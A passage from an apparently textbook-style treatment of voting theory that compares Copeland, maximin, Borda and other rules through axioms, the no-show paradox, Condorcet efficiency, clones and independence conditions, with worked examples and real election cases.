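The reason to accept this risk is that maximin uses the size of majorities, which Copeland ignores. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) identify ignoring margins as the weakness behind their worst-case example for Copeland. Ignoring margins also explains why Copeland ties so often when there is no Condorcet winner.

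### Axioms for Copeland

Henriet characterized Copeland in 1985. When no contests are tied, three conditions single it out among the rules that use only the information about who beats whom:

- **Neutrality:** the names of the candidates do not matter.
- **Strong monotonicity:** if one of a winner's losses becomes a win and no other result changes, that candidate wins alone.
- **Independence of cycles:** reversing every result in a cycle does not change the winners.

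Copeland satisfies the last condition because each candidate in a cycle has one win and one loss within it before and after the reversal. In the 36-voter election, c beats d, d beats b and b beats c. If all three results are reversed, c loses to d instead of b but still has three wins and remains the Copeland winner.

The proof in the other direction uses a fact about tournaments, which are majority graphs without ties. If every candidate has the same number of wins in two tournaments, reversing three-candidate cycles can turn one into the other. Under independence of cycles, the result therefore depends only on the number of wins each candidate has. By neutrality, candidates with equal numbers of wins must win or lose together, and strong monotonicity ensures that more wins are better.

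Independence of cycles closely resembles Saari's argument for Borda. Saari discards the cyclic part of the margins, and reversing a cycle of wins does not change the Copeland result. A majoritarian who rejects Saari's argument because cycles contain real information about pairs of candidates has a similar reason to doubt this axiom, and therefore Copeland.

### Axioms for maximin with three candidates

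Holliday and Pacuit extend May's theorem to three candidates and arrive at maximin. They keep anonymity and neutrality and add these conditions:

- **Weak positive responsiveness:** if one voter moves a winner from last place to first, that candidate wins alone.
- **Positive involvement:** adding a voter who ranks a winner first cannot make that winner lose.
- **Near immunity to spoilers:** if a would win alone without b in the race, and a beats b head to head, then b's entry cannot make a lose unless b wins.
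- **Homogeneity:** a winner still wins if every ballot is doubled.
- **Block preservation:** a winner still wins after the addition of one ballot for each possible ranking.

Any rule for two or three candidates that satisfies all of these must choose from the maximin winners, though it may break ties between them in its own way. Holliday and Pacuit also show that the theorem holds without anonymity.

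A numerical example illustrates part of the proof. The conditions imply that a Condorcet winner must win alone. Suppose there is a cycle in which a beats b by 2, b beats c by 4, and c beats a by 6. Add five voters with the ballot acb. Candidate c now beats both a and b by 1, so c must win alone. But all five new voters ranked a first, so by positive involvement a would still be winning if a had won before. Hence a did not win in the original election.

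The same method rules out c. If three voters with the ballot cba join the original election, b beats both a and c by 1 and must win alone, even though the new voters rank c first. That leaves only b, the maximin winner, whose worst defeat is by 2. If instead b beats c by 6 and c beats a by 4, the method excludes c but not a. In that case, the proof uses the other conditions to turn the election into one like the original.

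Borda satisfies every condition on the list except near immunity to spoilers, so with three candidates the choice between Borda and maximin can depend on that condition alone. Holliday and Pacuit show that Condorcet consistency can replace near immunity to spoilers in the theorem, and the choice then depends on whether one accepts the Condorcet principle. Copeland violates weak positive responsiveness, because moving a candidate from last to first on one ballot often leaves a three-way tie unchanged.

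The theorem is a weaker argument for maximin when there are more candidates. With three candidates, several other rules, including Kemeny's, choose only from among the maximin winners, so the theorem supports them too. Maximin's most controversial results require at least four candidates. With three, it never elects a Condorcet loser, because if there is one, the other two candidates either tie with each other or one of them is the Condorcet winner. Holliday and Pacuit found no other known rule that satisfies their conditions for more than three candidates, but they did not prove that maximin is the only one.

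### How often scoring rules elect the Condorcet winner

Every scoring rule sometimes fails to elect a Condorcet winner, but some fail much more often than others. The Condorcet efficiency of a rule is the probability that it elects the Condorcet winner, given that there is one. This probability depends on how likely each profile is, and most calculations use one of two models.

Under impartial culture, each voter picks a ranking independently, with all rankings equally likely. Under impartial anonymous culture, every possible list of ballot counts is equally likely. With three candidates, the list has six counts, one for each ranking, which add up to the number of voters, *n*. Lopsided electorates are much more common in the second model, because independent random choices in a large electorate nearly always produce almost equal counts for every ranking.

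The table gives the efficiencies for three candidates as the number of voters grows without limit. The figures for plurality, with and without a runoff between the top two, come from Brams and Fishburn, and those for veto and Borda come from Gehrlein's work with Fishburn and Lepelley.

| Rule | Impartial culture | Impartial anonymous culture |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.757 | 0.881 |
| Veto | 0.757 | 0.630 |
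| Borda | 0.901 | 0.911 |
| Plurality with runoff | 0.963 | 0.969 |
| Copeland and maximin | 1 | 1 |

Borda elects the Condorcet winner about nine times in ten under both impartial culture and impartial anonymous culture. Gehrlein and Fishburn proved that, for three candidates under impartial culture, Borda has the highest Condorcet efficiency of all scoring rules. Cervone, Gehrlein and Zwicker later found that under impartial anonymous culture the best score for second place is about 0.37, between plurality's 0 and Borda's 0.5. The advantage of Borda's equal steps therefore depends partly on the model.

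Veto does worse in the second model. When most voters agree on who is worst, as they do about C in Condorcet's example, the few remaining last-place votes decide between the other two.

The runoff does better than Borda because its second round is a majority vote, which the Condorcet winner always wins if they reach it. Brams and Fishburn note that for most rules, efficiency rises as voters' opinions become more alike.

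### Evidence from real elections

Under impartial culture, about 91 percent of large three-candidate elections have a Condorcet winner. Durand observes that Condorcet winners are extremely frequent in real data, which suggests that cycles are rarer in practice than under this model. Copeland and maximin both elect the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, so they would then rarely disagree.

Xia's count of ties in the PrefLib data shows a limit to this agreement. Maximin tied in 6.8 percent of the profiles, and none of these has a Condorcet winner, because maximin never ties when there is one. This figure is a poor estimate for public elections because some PrefLib profiles have very few voters.

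Cycles occur in public elections. Neither the 2021 city council election in Ward 2 of Minneapolis nor the 2022 school director election in Oakland's District 4 had a Condorcet winner. In such cases, Copeland and maximin can give different results even though both follow majorities.

More often than not, there is a Condorcet winner, but the rule in use may not elect that candidate. Graham-Squire and McCune examined 182 American instant-runoff elections held between 2004 and 2022 and found that instant-runoff voting rarely failed to elect the Condorcet winner. This does not show how often plurality or Borda would have elected that candidate.

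The 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, was one of the exceptions. Zwicker reports that Kiss won under instant-runoff voting, Wright had the most first-place votes, and one analysis identified a third candidate, Montroll, as the Condorcet winner. The city later repealed instant-runoff voting. Mary Peltola won Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022, although Nick Begich would have beaten both her and Sarah Palin head to head. Begich had the fewest first-place votes of the three.

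A Condorcet winner can have little first-place support. François Bayrou finished fifth in the first round of the 2012 French presidential election, yet Zwicker cites data suggesting that he may have been the Condorcet winner, depending on how researchers correct for bias in their sample of voters. People who think a president needs many enthusiastic supporters may see this as a reason to reject the Condorcet principle. A majoritarian would instead object that plurality counts only first choices, and so misses any majorities that preferred Bayrou to each of his main rivals.

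## What happens when voters join the election

Maximin elects d in the 36-voter election. If a 37th voter joins with the ballot cdabe, d's loss to c grows from 2 to 3 and a's loss to b shrinks from 4 to 3. Both a and d now have a worst margin of −3, the highest of the five candidates, so they tie. If ties are broken alphabetically, a wins. The new voter prefers d to a, and so would have got a better result by not voting.

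Fishburn and Brams found a similar failure in instant-runoff voting in 1983 and called it the no-show paradox. A rule satisfies participation if this never happens, meaning that no voter gets a worse result by voting sincerely than by abstaining. The condition is simplest for rules that always return one winner, so unless stated otherwise, ties here go to the candidate who comes first in a fixed order.

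Every positional scoring rule satisfies participation. Suppose x wins without the new voter, who prefers x to some candidate y. Then x either has more points than y or is tied with y and comes earlier in the tie-breaking order. The new ballot ranks x above y, so it gives x at least as many points as y. So y cannot overtake x, and the winner cannot change to anyone the voter likes less.

### Moulin's theorem

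Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more candidates, no Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies participation. The proof used electorates of up to 25 voters. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, reduced the number to 12 and showed that it cannot go lower.

Their proof starts with ten voters: two abdc, three bdca, three cabd and two dcab. Exchanging a with d and b with c leaves the number of each ballot unchanged, so it is enough to rule out electing a or b. Under participation, the winner cannot get worse for voters with the same ballot when they join, or better for them when they leave.

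1. Two abcd voters join. The winner must still be a or b.
2. Suppose it is a. Two bdca voters, who rank a last, leave, and an acdb voter joins. Candidate a must still win, but c now beats everyone by one vote. So the winner in step 1 was b.
3. From the electorate in step 1, a dcab voter leaves, and b must still win because this voter ranks b last. Then two cabd voters leave, after which the winner must be b or d.
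4. If it is b, let two badc voters join. Candidate b must still win, but a is now the Condorcet winner.
5. If it is d, let an abcd voter leave and three dcba voters join. Candidate d must still win, but b is now the Condorcet winner.

The proof also covers more candidates, who can go at the bottom of every ballot. The electorate never has more than 12 voters.

With four candidates and at most 11 voters, a Condorcet-consistent rule can avoid the paradox. Brandt, Geist and Peters found one, a table that assigns a winner to each of the 1,204,215 possible sets of margins. It elects a maximin winner in 99.8 percent of them. About 80 percent of the sets have a Condorcet winner, whom both rules must elect, so the table disagrees with maximin in roughly 1 percent of the rest. Unlike maximin, the table never elects a Condorcet loser. These percentages count possible sets of margins, which are not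 equally likely in real elections.

Allowing ties slightly raises the number of voters at which the paradox becomes unavoidable. That number is 17 if voters judge a tie by the best candidate in it, and 14 if they judge it by the worst.

### How a SAT solver found the bound

A SAT solver is a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true. Brandt, Geist and Peters wrote a formula using statements such as "the rule elects b in this electorate". The formula requires that each electorate has exactly one winner, that a Condorcet winner wins, and that the result never gets worse for a voter who joins.

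Four candidates allow 24 rankings, so 12 voters can produce more than 10^16 profiles, too many to list. The researchers therefore first considered only rules that depend on margins. The formula for 15 voters still had 50 million variables and two billion clauses, but the solver needed only 50 minutes.

The solver found a solution for 11 voters, which is the table described above, and showed that none exists for 12. The researchers then extracted a small set of clauses that contradict each other. These clauses involved only ten of the 24 rankings, and every electorate in them contained the ballots abdc, bdca, cabd and dcab. This made it feasible to search again over full profiles of that kind, without assuming that only margins matter. The contradiction remained, so the theorem holds for all rules, and people can check the five-step proof by hand.

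### Maximin with four candidates and with three

The voter with the ballot cdabe was worse off partly because the tie was broken alphabetically, in favor of a. But no way of breaking maximin's ties avoids the paradox in every election. Brandt, Geist and Peters prove this using six voters with these ballots: one abdc, two bdca, two cabd and one dcab. The table gives each candidate's worst margin before and after a seventh voter joins.

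| Candidate | Six voters | With abcd added | With dcba added |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −4 | −3 | −5 |
| b | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| c | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| d | −4 | −5 | −3 |

Candidates b and c tie in the first column. If b wins the tie-break, an abcd voter who joins makes c the sole winner despite preferring b. If c wins the tie-break, a dcba voter who joins makes b the sole winner and is also worse off. With six voters or fewer, some way of breaking ties avoids the paradox.

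With three candidates, maximin satisfies participation under any fixed tie-breaking order, as Moulin showed. When an abc voter joins, both of a's margins rise by 1 and both of c's fall by 1. Candidate b gains against c and loses against a, so b's worst margin rises or falls by 1. If a was winning, nobody can overtake a. If b was winning, c cannot overtake b, because c's worst margin falls by 1 and b's cannot fall by more. With a fourth candidate, d, at the bottom of the ballot, c's worst margin may be against d, and then it rises, as it does when the abcd voter joins the six above.

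Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, prove a kind of converse. A Condorcet-consistent rule for three candidates must choose from the maximin winners if it gives the same result when every ballot is doubled and satisfies participation, with voters judging a tie by the tied candidate they like best. The theorem resembles Holliday and Pacuit's extension of May's theorem but needs neither anonymity nor neutrality. It is a stronger argument for maximin than any available for four candidates, where every Condorcet-consistent rule fails participation.

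### Positive involvement

Participation requires that adding a ballot that ranks x above y never changes the winner from x to y. Positive involvement, which the previous section used as an axiom for maximin, requires only that a winner x still wins after a ballot ranking x first is added. Maximin satisfies positive involvement for any number of candidates, because the new ballot raises all of x's margins, and therefore x's worst margin, by 1, while no rival's worst margin can rise by more than 1.

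Maximin also satisfies negative involvement, which says that adding a voter who ranks a losing candidate last cannot make that candidate win. The new ballot lowers all of that candidate's margins by 1, and no other candidate's worst margin can fall by more than 1. Scoring rules satisfy both conditions because no place earns more points than first or fewer than last.

Copeland violates positive involvement. Suppose two voters rank abcd, one ranks bcda and one ranks cdab. Then a bacd voter joins.

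| Candidate | Before: wins, ties, losses | After: wins, losses |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 2, 0 | 3, 0 |
| b | 2, 0, 1 | 2, 1 |
| c | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| d | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 3 |

With the first four voters, b is the sole winner under Copeland-0 and ties with a under Copeland-1/2. The new voter ranks b first but also breaks a's ties with c and d, which makes a the Condorcet winner. Adding a ballot that ranks b first therefore makes b lose under both Copeland rules. Maximin elects a before and after the new voter joins.

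The example doesn't work when alpha is above 1/2, because a then wins from the start. A three-candidate example works for every alpha above 0, including Llull's rule. Two voters rank abc, one ranks bca and two rank cab, so each candidate has one win and all three tie. If a voter who ranks bac joins, c's win over a becomes a tie. Candidate a now has a win and a tie, b still has only a win, and a is the sole winner.

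Few Condorcet-consistent rules satisfy positive involvement. Holliday and Pacuit point out that Black's rule, which elects the Borda winner when there is no Condorcet winner, violates it even with three candidates. The version of Nanson's rule that drops candidates with below-average Borda scores also violates it. In an example from Brandt, Dong and Peters, two voters have the ranking acb, two have bac and two have cba, and all three candidates tie. Adding a voter with the ranking cab makes a the sole winner, so c loses after gaining a voter who ranks it first. Rules that combine Borda scores with the Condorcet principle can therefore violate positive involvement, even though Borda and maximin both satisfy it.

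### Four conditions that no rule can meet

Maximin's best-known flaw is that it can elect a Condorcet loser. Holliday (2026), in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement*, proves that correcting this flaw has a price. No rule for any number of candidates meets all of these conditions:

- **Condorcet winner criterion:** another name for Condorcet consistency.
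- **Condorcet loser criterion:** a Condorcet loser never wins.
- **Positive involvement.**
- **Resolvability:** if several candidates tie for the win, adding one suitable voter can make any chosen one of them the sole winner.

The proof relies on defensible candidates. A candidate x is defensible if, for every y who beats x head to head, some z beats y by at least as much as y beats x. If x wins and supporters of y demand that y replace x, the same argument would justify replacing y with z.

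A rule that meets the Condorcet winner criterion and positive involvement can elect only defensible candidates, by the same argument as the three-candidate theorem in the previous section. For example, suppose y beats x by 10 and y's worst loss is by 6. Adding seven voters who rank x first and y second would make y the Condorcet winner, so by positive involvement x cannot have been winning before they joined.

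Holliday then considers 219 voters, of whom 69 rank the candidates daceb, 64 ebacd, 46 bcaed, 20 cdeba, 18 dbace and two edcba. Suppose a rule meets all four conditions.

| Step | Change to the electorate | Defensible candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | a, d | a wins alone |
| 2 | 26 adbec voters join | not needed | a still wins, and can be made sole winner |
| 3 | seven daceb voters leave | b, d | b wins alone |
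| 4 | 23 bdeac voters join | not needed | b still wins, and can be made sole winner |
| 5 | seven dbace voters leave | d | d wins alone |

In step 1, d is the Condorcet loser, which leaves only a. In step 2, a stays among the winners by positive involvement. If a ties with someone, by resolvability we can add one voter who makes a the sole winner, and this voter stays for the remaining steps.

Candidate d cannot win in step 3. If d did, d would still win after the seven daceb voters returned, because they rank d first. But a was the sole winner with those voters present. So b wins. Step 4 works like step 2, with another extra voter if necessary. In step 5, only d is defensible, so d must win. If the seven dbace voters return, d should still be among the winners, but b was the sole winner with them present, which is a contradiction. The one or two extra voters don't affect the argument, because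 the margins in steps 3 and 5 are far enough apart for their order to stay the same.

The ballots also show where the familiar rules depart from the argument. Maximin elects d in step 1, since d's worst loss is by 41 and a's is by 81. Borda elects a in step 1 but still elects a in step 3, where a is no longer defensible. Borda fails only the Condorcet winner criterion, and maximin fails only the Condorcet loser criterion. Copeland meets both but fails the other two conditions. One more voter would be far from enough to break its three-way tie among 304 voters, described earlier.

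Weakening resolvability to allow any fixed number of added voters to break a tie doesn't avoid the contradiction. If the limit is ten, for example, copying every voter in the proof ten times gives the same result. Holliday also proves versions of the theorem with negative involvement in place of positive involvement. Another version replaces the Condorcet loser criterion with independence of clones, which limits the effect of adding candidates who are ranked next to each other on every ballot.

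### The leximax repair

Maximin satisfies resolvability only if the added voter may rank candidates as equals. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 10, while d loses to all three by 10. All four tie under maximin. A ballot with d first and the others tied below raises d's worst margin to −9 and makes d the sole winner. No strict ballot can do this, because any strict order of a, b and c puts at least one of them above the candidate it lost to. The higher-ranked one's worst margin then also rises to −9, so d is not the sole winner.

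Leximax corrects this by comparing second-worst margins when the worst ones are equal, then third-worst margins, and so on. In the example, d has three losses and a, b and c have one each, so d drops out of the tie. The ballot abcd would then make a the sole winner. Holliday notes that leximax meets the Condorcet winner criterion, positive involvement and resolvability on strict ballots. It can still elect a Condorcet loser, because it chooses only among maximin winners.

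With three candidates, leximax is maximin with ties broken by Borda score. In the 304-voter election, where a and b tie under maximin, b's other margin is 102 and a's is 100, so leximax elects b. Brandt, Dong and Peters call the rule leximin. They show that with three candidates it is the only neutral rule based on margins that chooses from the maximin winners and is positively responsive in the sense of May's theorem.

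Holliday's proof needs five candidates. With three or fewer, maximin meets all four conditions. Holliday's paper leaves the four-candidate case open, though *An impossibility theorem concerning positive involvement in voting* (Holliday 2024) had already excluded a large class of rules, those that depend only on the order of the margins from largest to smallest. This class includes maximin and leximax. A four-candidate rule that met all the conditions would have to use more information than that order.

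### How much the failures matter

Under a Condorcet-consistent rule, the no-show paradox cannot occur if there is a Condorcet winner both before and after the new voter joins. The new ballot adds to the original winner's majorities over the candidates the voter likes less, so none of them can become the new Condorcet winner. The paradox can therefore occur only if there is a cycle or a tied contest before or after the voter joins, and most real elections, as noted earlier, have a Condorcet winner.

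Simulations give similar results when there are few candidates. Brandt, Hofbauer and Strobel (2019) studied six Condorcet-consistent rules. With four candidates, the probability of the paradox was below 4 percent for every rule except Copeland, under every model of voters' preferences they tried. The probability rises considerably with more candidates.

Holliday and Pacuit (2021), who report these results in *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting*, argue that low percentages can mislead. One voter rarely changes the outcome in a large electorate, so any failure that depends on one voter will look rare. They compare the probability that a new voter makes a winner lose with the probability that this happens when the winner is the voter's favorite. The second should be zero, but for Copeland and several other rules it is a surprisingly large fraction of the first, especially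 with many candidates. This pattern persists under different models of voters' preferences.

The no-show paradox is a fair way to judge whether a rule responds sensibly to votes, but it is little help in deciding whether to vote. To benefit from abstaining, a voter would need to know the other ballots almost exactly, and a voter with that knowledge might do just as well by casting an insincere ballot. Someone who cares mainly about turnout can reasonably ignore the paradox in a large election. Instant-runoff voting can also produce it and, according to one analysis that Zwicker cites, did so in Burlington in 2009.

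Holliday and Pacuit also doubt that every violation of participation is a fault. When there is a cycle, a voter who prefers x to y may rank x's most dangerous rival above both. The abcd voter in the seven-voter example prefers b to c but also adds a vote to a's majority over b, which is b's only loss. Maximin's response follows from the ballot's rankings, even though it leaves the voter worse off.

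That excuse is weaker when a candidate loses because of an additional first-place vote, since the ballot ranks nobody above that candidate. A defender of Copeland could say that the bacd voter also helped a against c and d, and that every Condorcet-consistent rule must elect a once that voter has joined. But this doesn't justify the earlier result, in which Copeland-0 elected b even though a had beaten b by 3 to 1 and lost to nobody.

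## What happens when candidates enter or withdraw

In the 36-voter election, the winner under each of the five rules can change if losing candidates withdraw, even though no voter changes how they rank the remaining candidates.

| Rule | Winner | Losers who withdraw | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | a | c, d and e | b |
| Veto | e | a | b |
| Borda | b | c | d |
| Maximin | d | b | c |
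| Copeland | c | d and e | b |

Under Borda, b drops from first place to last when c withdraws, because b loses its 10-vote win over c and keeps two 4-vote defeats. Under veto, e drops from first to last when a withdraws, because eight of the 15 voters who ranked a last now rank e last.

Any rule that uses majority rule when there are only two candidates would have the same problem here. There is no Condorcet winner, so whoever wins would lose a two-way race against some other candidate. If everyone except those two withdraws, the winner changes.

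Kenneth Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives rules out such changes. It applies to rules that rank all the candidates, and it requires the order of x and y in the result to depend only on how each voter ranks x against y. Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no rule that produces a ranking for every profile can satisfy both this condition and the Pareto property unless one voter is a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail.

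All the rules here violate Arrow's condition. The ballots abc, bca and cab produce a three-way tie under all of them. If the last two voters move c to the bottom, the ballots become abc, bac and abc. No voter has changed their order of a and b, but plurality, Borda, maximin and Copeland now rank a above b. Veto violates the condition even with one voter, since the ballot acb puts a ahead of b and abc makes them tie.

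Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2022) use this kind of example in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle* to argue that the condition is too strong. Nothing counts against a's majority over b when c is at the bottom, but in the cycle the majorities for b over c and c over a do. A rule that rejected every candidate who lost to another by a majority would then have nobody left to elect. Every rule here fails Arrow's condition, so it is more useful to ask what kind of candidate can change the result and whom the change helps.

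### Vote splitting and clones

When Nicolaus Tideman was 12, he ran for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle and also nominated her best friend, Charlotte. Tideman (1987) recalls in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* that he won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If each girl's supporters ranked the other girl second, Michelle would have won a two-way race against him by 23 to 13.

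Michelle and Charlotte would then be clones. A set of clones contains at least two candidates, but not all of them, and no voter ranks an outsider between its members. Under Tideman's independence of clones criterion, removing a clone must not change whether any given outsider wins or whether the winner comes from the set of clones.

Plurality fails because clones split their supporters' votes, whereas Borda fails because adding a clone can help a candidate win. Suppose three voters prefer a to b and two prefer b to a, so a wins. Then b′ enters, and every voter ranks b′ just below b. The ballots are now three abb′ and two bb′a, the same five-voter election that some of Borda's defenders use to present b as a good compromise. Candidate b now beats a, the majority's first choice, by 7 points to 6, only because b′ entered.

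Veto also elects b, who has no last places, while a has two. It would elect b even if 99 of 100 voters ranked a first, because b′ would take all 99 last places that b had in the two-way race.

With three candidates, let s2 again be the score for second place. If a share *p* of the voters have the ballot abb′ and the rest have bb′a, b beats a whenever

*p* < 1/(2 − s2)

The limit is 1/2 for plurality, 2/3 for Borda and 1 for veto. Whenever s2 is above 0, some majorities for a are too small for a to win once the clone enters. Plurality avoids this problem but lets clones split votes, so no scoring rule that uses majority rule for two candidates is independent of clones.

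Adding more clones makes the problem worse under Borda. Suppose *k* clones stand directly below b on every ballot. Then b trails a by one point on each ballot that prefers a, but leads by *k* + 1 points on each ballot that prefers b. Nine clones are enough to elect b even if only ten of 100 voters prefer b to a. With *m* candidates, a candidate is certain to win under Borda only if more than (*m* − 1)/*m* of the voters rank that candidate first. For ten candidates, this threshold is 90 percent.

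This strategy requires voters to agree on which clone is best, so a party using it under Borda needs a clear favorite and some weaker copies. Suppose six voters prefer a to both b and b′, four prefer both to a, and half of each group ranks b′ above b. Then a wins with 12 points to 9 for each clone.

Borda can reject a majority's first choice in real elections too. In Alaska's 2022 election for House District 6, Sarah Vance, a Republican, had 4,960 of the 9,519 first places, but Fox and Bruyns found that Borda with averaging for incomplete ballots would have elected Louis Flora, an independent, by 92.5 points. If the other independent, Ginger Bryant, had withdrawn, Vance would have won. Rounding up would have elected Vance even with Bryant in the race. Of 228 American elections in which a candidate had a majority of first places, averaging rejected that candidate in only one, and rounding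 up and rounding down did so in only three each.

### Clones under Copeland and maximin

Under Copeland, clones can help a candidate who beats them. In the three-way tie from the ballots abc, bca and cab, replace b, who loses to a, with three clones:

- a b1 b2 b3 c
- b2 b3 b1 c a
- c a b3 b1 b2

The three clones form a cycle among themselves. Each beats c and one other clone, so each has two wins. Candidate c still beats only a. The party's extra nominations have given a, its strongest opponent, two more wins. Candidate a now beats all three clones and is the sole winner with three wins.

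Under maximin, replacing a candidate with two clones does not change the result, apart from which clone might win, but replacing it with three can. With two clones, at least one does not lose to the other, so its worst margin is the same as the original candidate's. The other candidates' worst margins also stay the same. With three clones in a cycle, each loses to another clone, possibly by a large margin.

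Tideman's example has 27 voters: six wxyz, five xywz, four ywxz, five zwxy, four zxyw and three zywx. In a two-candidate race, w, x or y would each beat z by 15 to 12, so z is the Condorcet loser. When all four run, maximin elects z. This is because w beats x by 9, x beats y by 13, and y beats w by 5, so the worst margins of w, x and y are −5, −9 and −13, while z's is −3. If w withdraws, x beats both remaining rivals and wins.

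Restricting maximin to the smallest dominant set would exclude z here but would not make the rule independent of clones. In another of Tideman's examples, v beats w by 9, w beats x by 11, and x beats v by 7. Each of these three clones beats y by 3 and loses to z by 1, and y beats z by 5. All five candidates are in the smallest dominant set, and maximin elects y, whose worst margin is −3. If v withdraws, w wins with a worst margin of −1.

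Instant-runoff voting is independent of clones, because when one clone drops out, its votes pass to another. Tideman proposed ranked pairs to combine this property with Condorcet consistency. The method accepts majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. The original version is independent of clones except possibly in some elections with ties, and Zavist and Tideman later corrected it.

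### When a Condorcet winner exists

A Condorcet winner remains the Condorcet winner when losing candidates withdraw, because withdrawals do not affect the contests between those who remain. The same is true when a new candidate enters and loses to the Condorcet winner. Maximin and Copeland always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one, so their result does not change in either case. Borda's result can change, as it did when b′ entered, even though a was the Condorcet winner both before and after.

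Even when there is a cycle, only some losing candidates can stop another candidate from winning. According to *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025), Copeland and maximin both satisfy immunity to spoilers, which is closely related to one of the axioms in Holliday and Pacuit's extension of May's theorem. If *a* would win without *b* and beats *b* head to head, adding *b* cannot make *a* lose to another existing candidate. Under Copeland, *a* gains a full point from beating *b*, and no other existing candidate can gain more. Under maximin, *a* gets no new defeat, and the other existing candidates' worst margins cannot improve.

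A losing entrant can therefore displace a winner under these two rules only by beating that winner. In the 36-voter election, c would win under maximin without b, and b beats c by 23 to 13. Such an entrant is arguably relevant, because a majority prefers the entrant to the displaced winner. This argument does not apply to b′, who loses to both a and b.

### How rankings change when candidates drop out

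A withdrawal can also reverse the order of the remaining candidates. Suppose six voters rank acb, five bca and four cba. Under plurality, a gets six votes, b five and c four, but if any one candidate withdraws, the order of the other two reverses. Without c, b beats a by 9 to 6; without b, c beats a by 9 to 6; and without a, c beats b by 10 to 5.

Saari proved that under plurality, for any choice of one ranking for each set of two or more candidates, some profile produces all of those rankings. With three candidates, adding a pair of opposite ballots changes the plurality scores but not the two-way margins, so adding enough of these pairs can produce any plurality ranking alongside any set of two-way results.

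Borda is more restricted because its scores come from the two-way contests. According to Doi and Nakamura, Saari proved in papers of 1989 and 1990 that, of all scoring rules, Borda allows the fewest inconsistent results across different sets of candidates. For example, b's margins in the 36-voter election sum to 6. They sum to 2 if a withdraws, −4 if c does, and 10 if d or e does. The sums for the four possible withdrawals total 18, three times the original sum, because each of b's contests remains in three of the four cases.

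With *m* candidates, the multiple is *m* − 2. So a candidate whose Borda score would be above average whichever single rival withdrew must also score above average in the full election. Such a candidate cannot come last under Borda, though they can under plurality. Even under Borda, b can still fall from first to last when c withdraws.

### Maskin's modified condition

Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that Arrow's condition is too strict because it prevents a rule from taking account of how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. Maskin's modified condition lets the order of x and y also depend on how many candidates each voter places between them. If no voter changes the order of x and y or the number of candidates between them, their order in the result must stay the same.

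The modified condition still rules out ordinary vote splitting. In one of Maskin's examples, 40 percent of voters rank Trump first, Kasich second and Rubio third, 25 percent rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump, and 35 percent rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins under plurality. If the second group moves Rubio to the bottom, Kasich wins with 60 percent. Nobody ranks Rubio between Kasich and Trump before or after the move, so the modified condition forbids this change of winner.

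Maskin proves that Borda is the only rule for ranking the candidates that satisfies the modified condition together with these six:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule produces a ranking for every profile.
- **Anonymity.**
- **Neutrality.**
- **Positive responsiveness:** if x rises relative to y on some ballots, x cannot fall relative to y in the result, and a tie between them becomes a lead for x.
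- **Ranking consistency:** if separate groups produce the same ranking without ties, its top candidate also comes first when the groups merge.
- **Continuity:** if x ranks at least as high as y in a sequence of profiles that approaches a limit, x also does so at the limit.

The central idea of the proof can be shown with three rankings. If equal numbers of voters rank xyz, zxy and yzx, anonymity and neutrality require a tie. Because x is directly above y in both xyz and zxy, voters can switch between these two ballots without affecting the tie between x and y. So x and y tie whenever one third of the voters rank yzx and each of the others ranks either xyz or zxy. By positive responsiveness, x is ahead of y if fewer than a third rank yzx, and y is ahead if more than a third do. One voter who ranks y two places above x therefore balances two who rank x one place above y, as under Borda. Maskin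 uses ranking consistency and continuity to combine simple cases like this one to cover general profiles.

Ranking consistency is much weaker than reinforcement, and Copeland and instant-runoff voting both satisfy it. But the theorem needs it, since Maskin cites a rule of Gendler's for three candidates that meets every other condition. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) studies rules other than Borda that weaker independence conditions permit. Maskin's proof also assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the theorem to finitely many voters, using a new axiom that limits how much a small change in voters' preferences can affect the outcome.

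A majoritarian can object to the modified condition itself. The ballots abc, bca and cab produce a tie by symmetry. If the last voter switches to abc, that voter still ranks a directly above b, so the condition requires a and b to remain tied. But two of the three voters now rank a first, and the cycle has disappeared. Ding and colleagues' objection to Arrow's condition applies here too, because the modified condition extends a tie caused by a cycle to an election without one.

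A second objection concerns clones. Maskin gives an example in which 45 percent of voters rank xzy and 55 percent rank yxz. Borda elects x, but if the first group switches to xyz, y wins. Maskin defends this difference much as Dummett did, by taking z's place between x and y as a sign of a stronger preference for x over y. The argument assumes that an observer knows nothing in advance that distinguishes the candidates. Under that assumption, the expected gap between a voter's first and third choices is larger than the gap between adjacent choices.

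But in the original example, z is a clone of x, directly below x on every ballot. Without z, y would win by 55 to 45. If a party nominated z because z resembles x, z's position is weak evidence of how far apart x and y are. Maskin anticipates this objection, arguing that society may choose its voting rule before it knows who the candidates will be, but this defence is weaker when the rule itself rewards parties for nominating clones.

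Maskin's claim that the modified condition prevents spoilers depends on defining a spoiler narrowly, as a candidate whom some voters move from the bottom of their ballots to the top. A clone placed directly below its original can change the winner without being a spoiler in this sense.

### How often losing candidates change the result

Fox and Bruyns looked for spoiler effects in 396 American ranked-ballot elections with ten or fewer candidates. They counted a spoiler effect if removing some set of losers would change the winner. Borda with averaging had spoiler effects in 4.3 percent of elections, compared with 3.3 percent for Borda with rounding up and 9.6 percent with rounding down. Two scoring scales that give extra weight to first place had rates of 4.8 and 5.1 percent.

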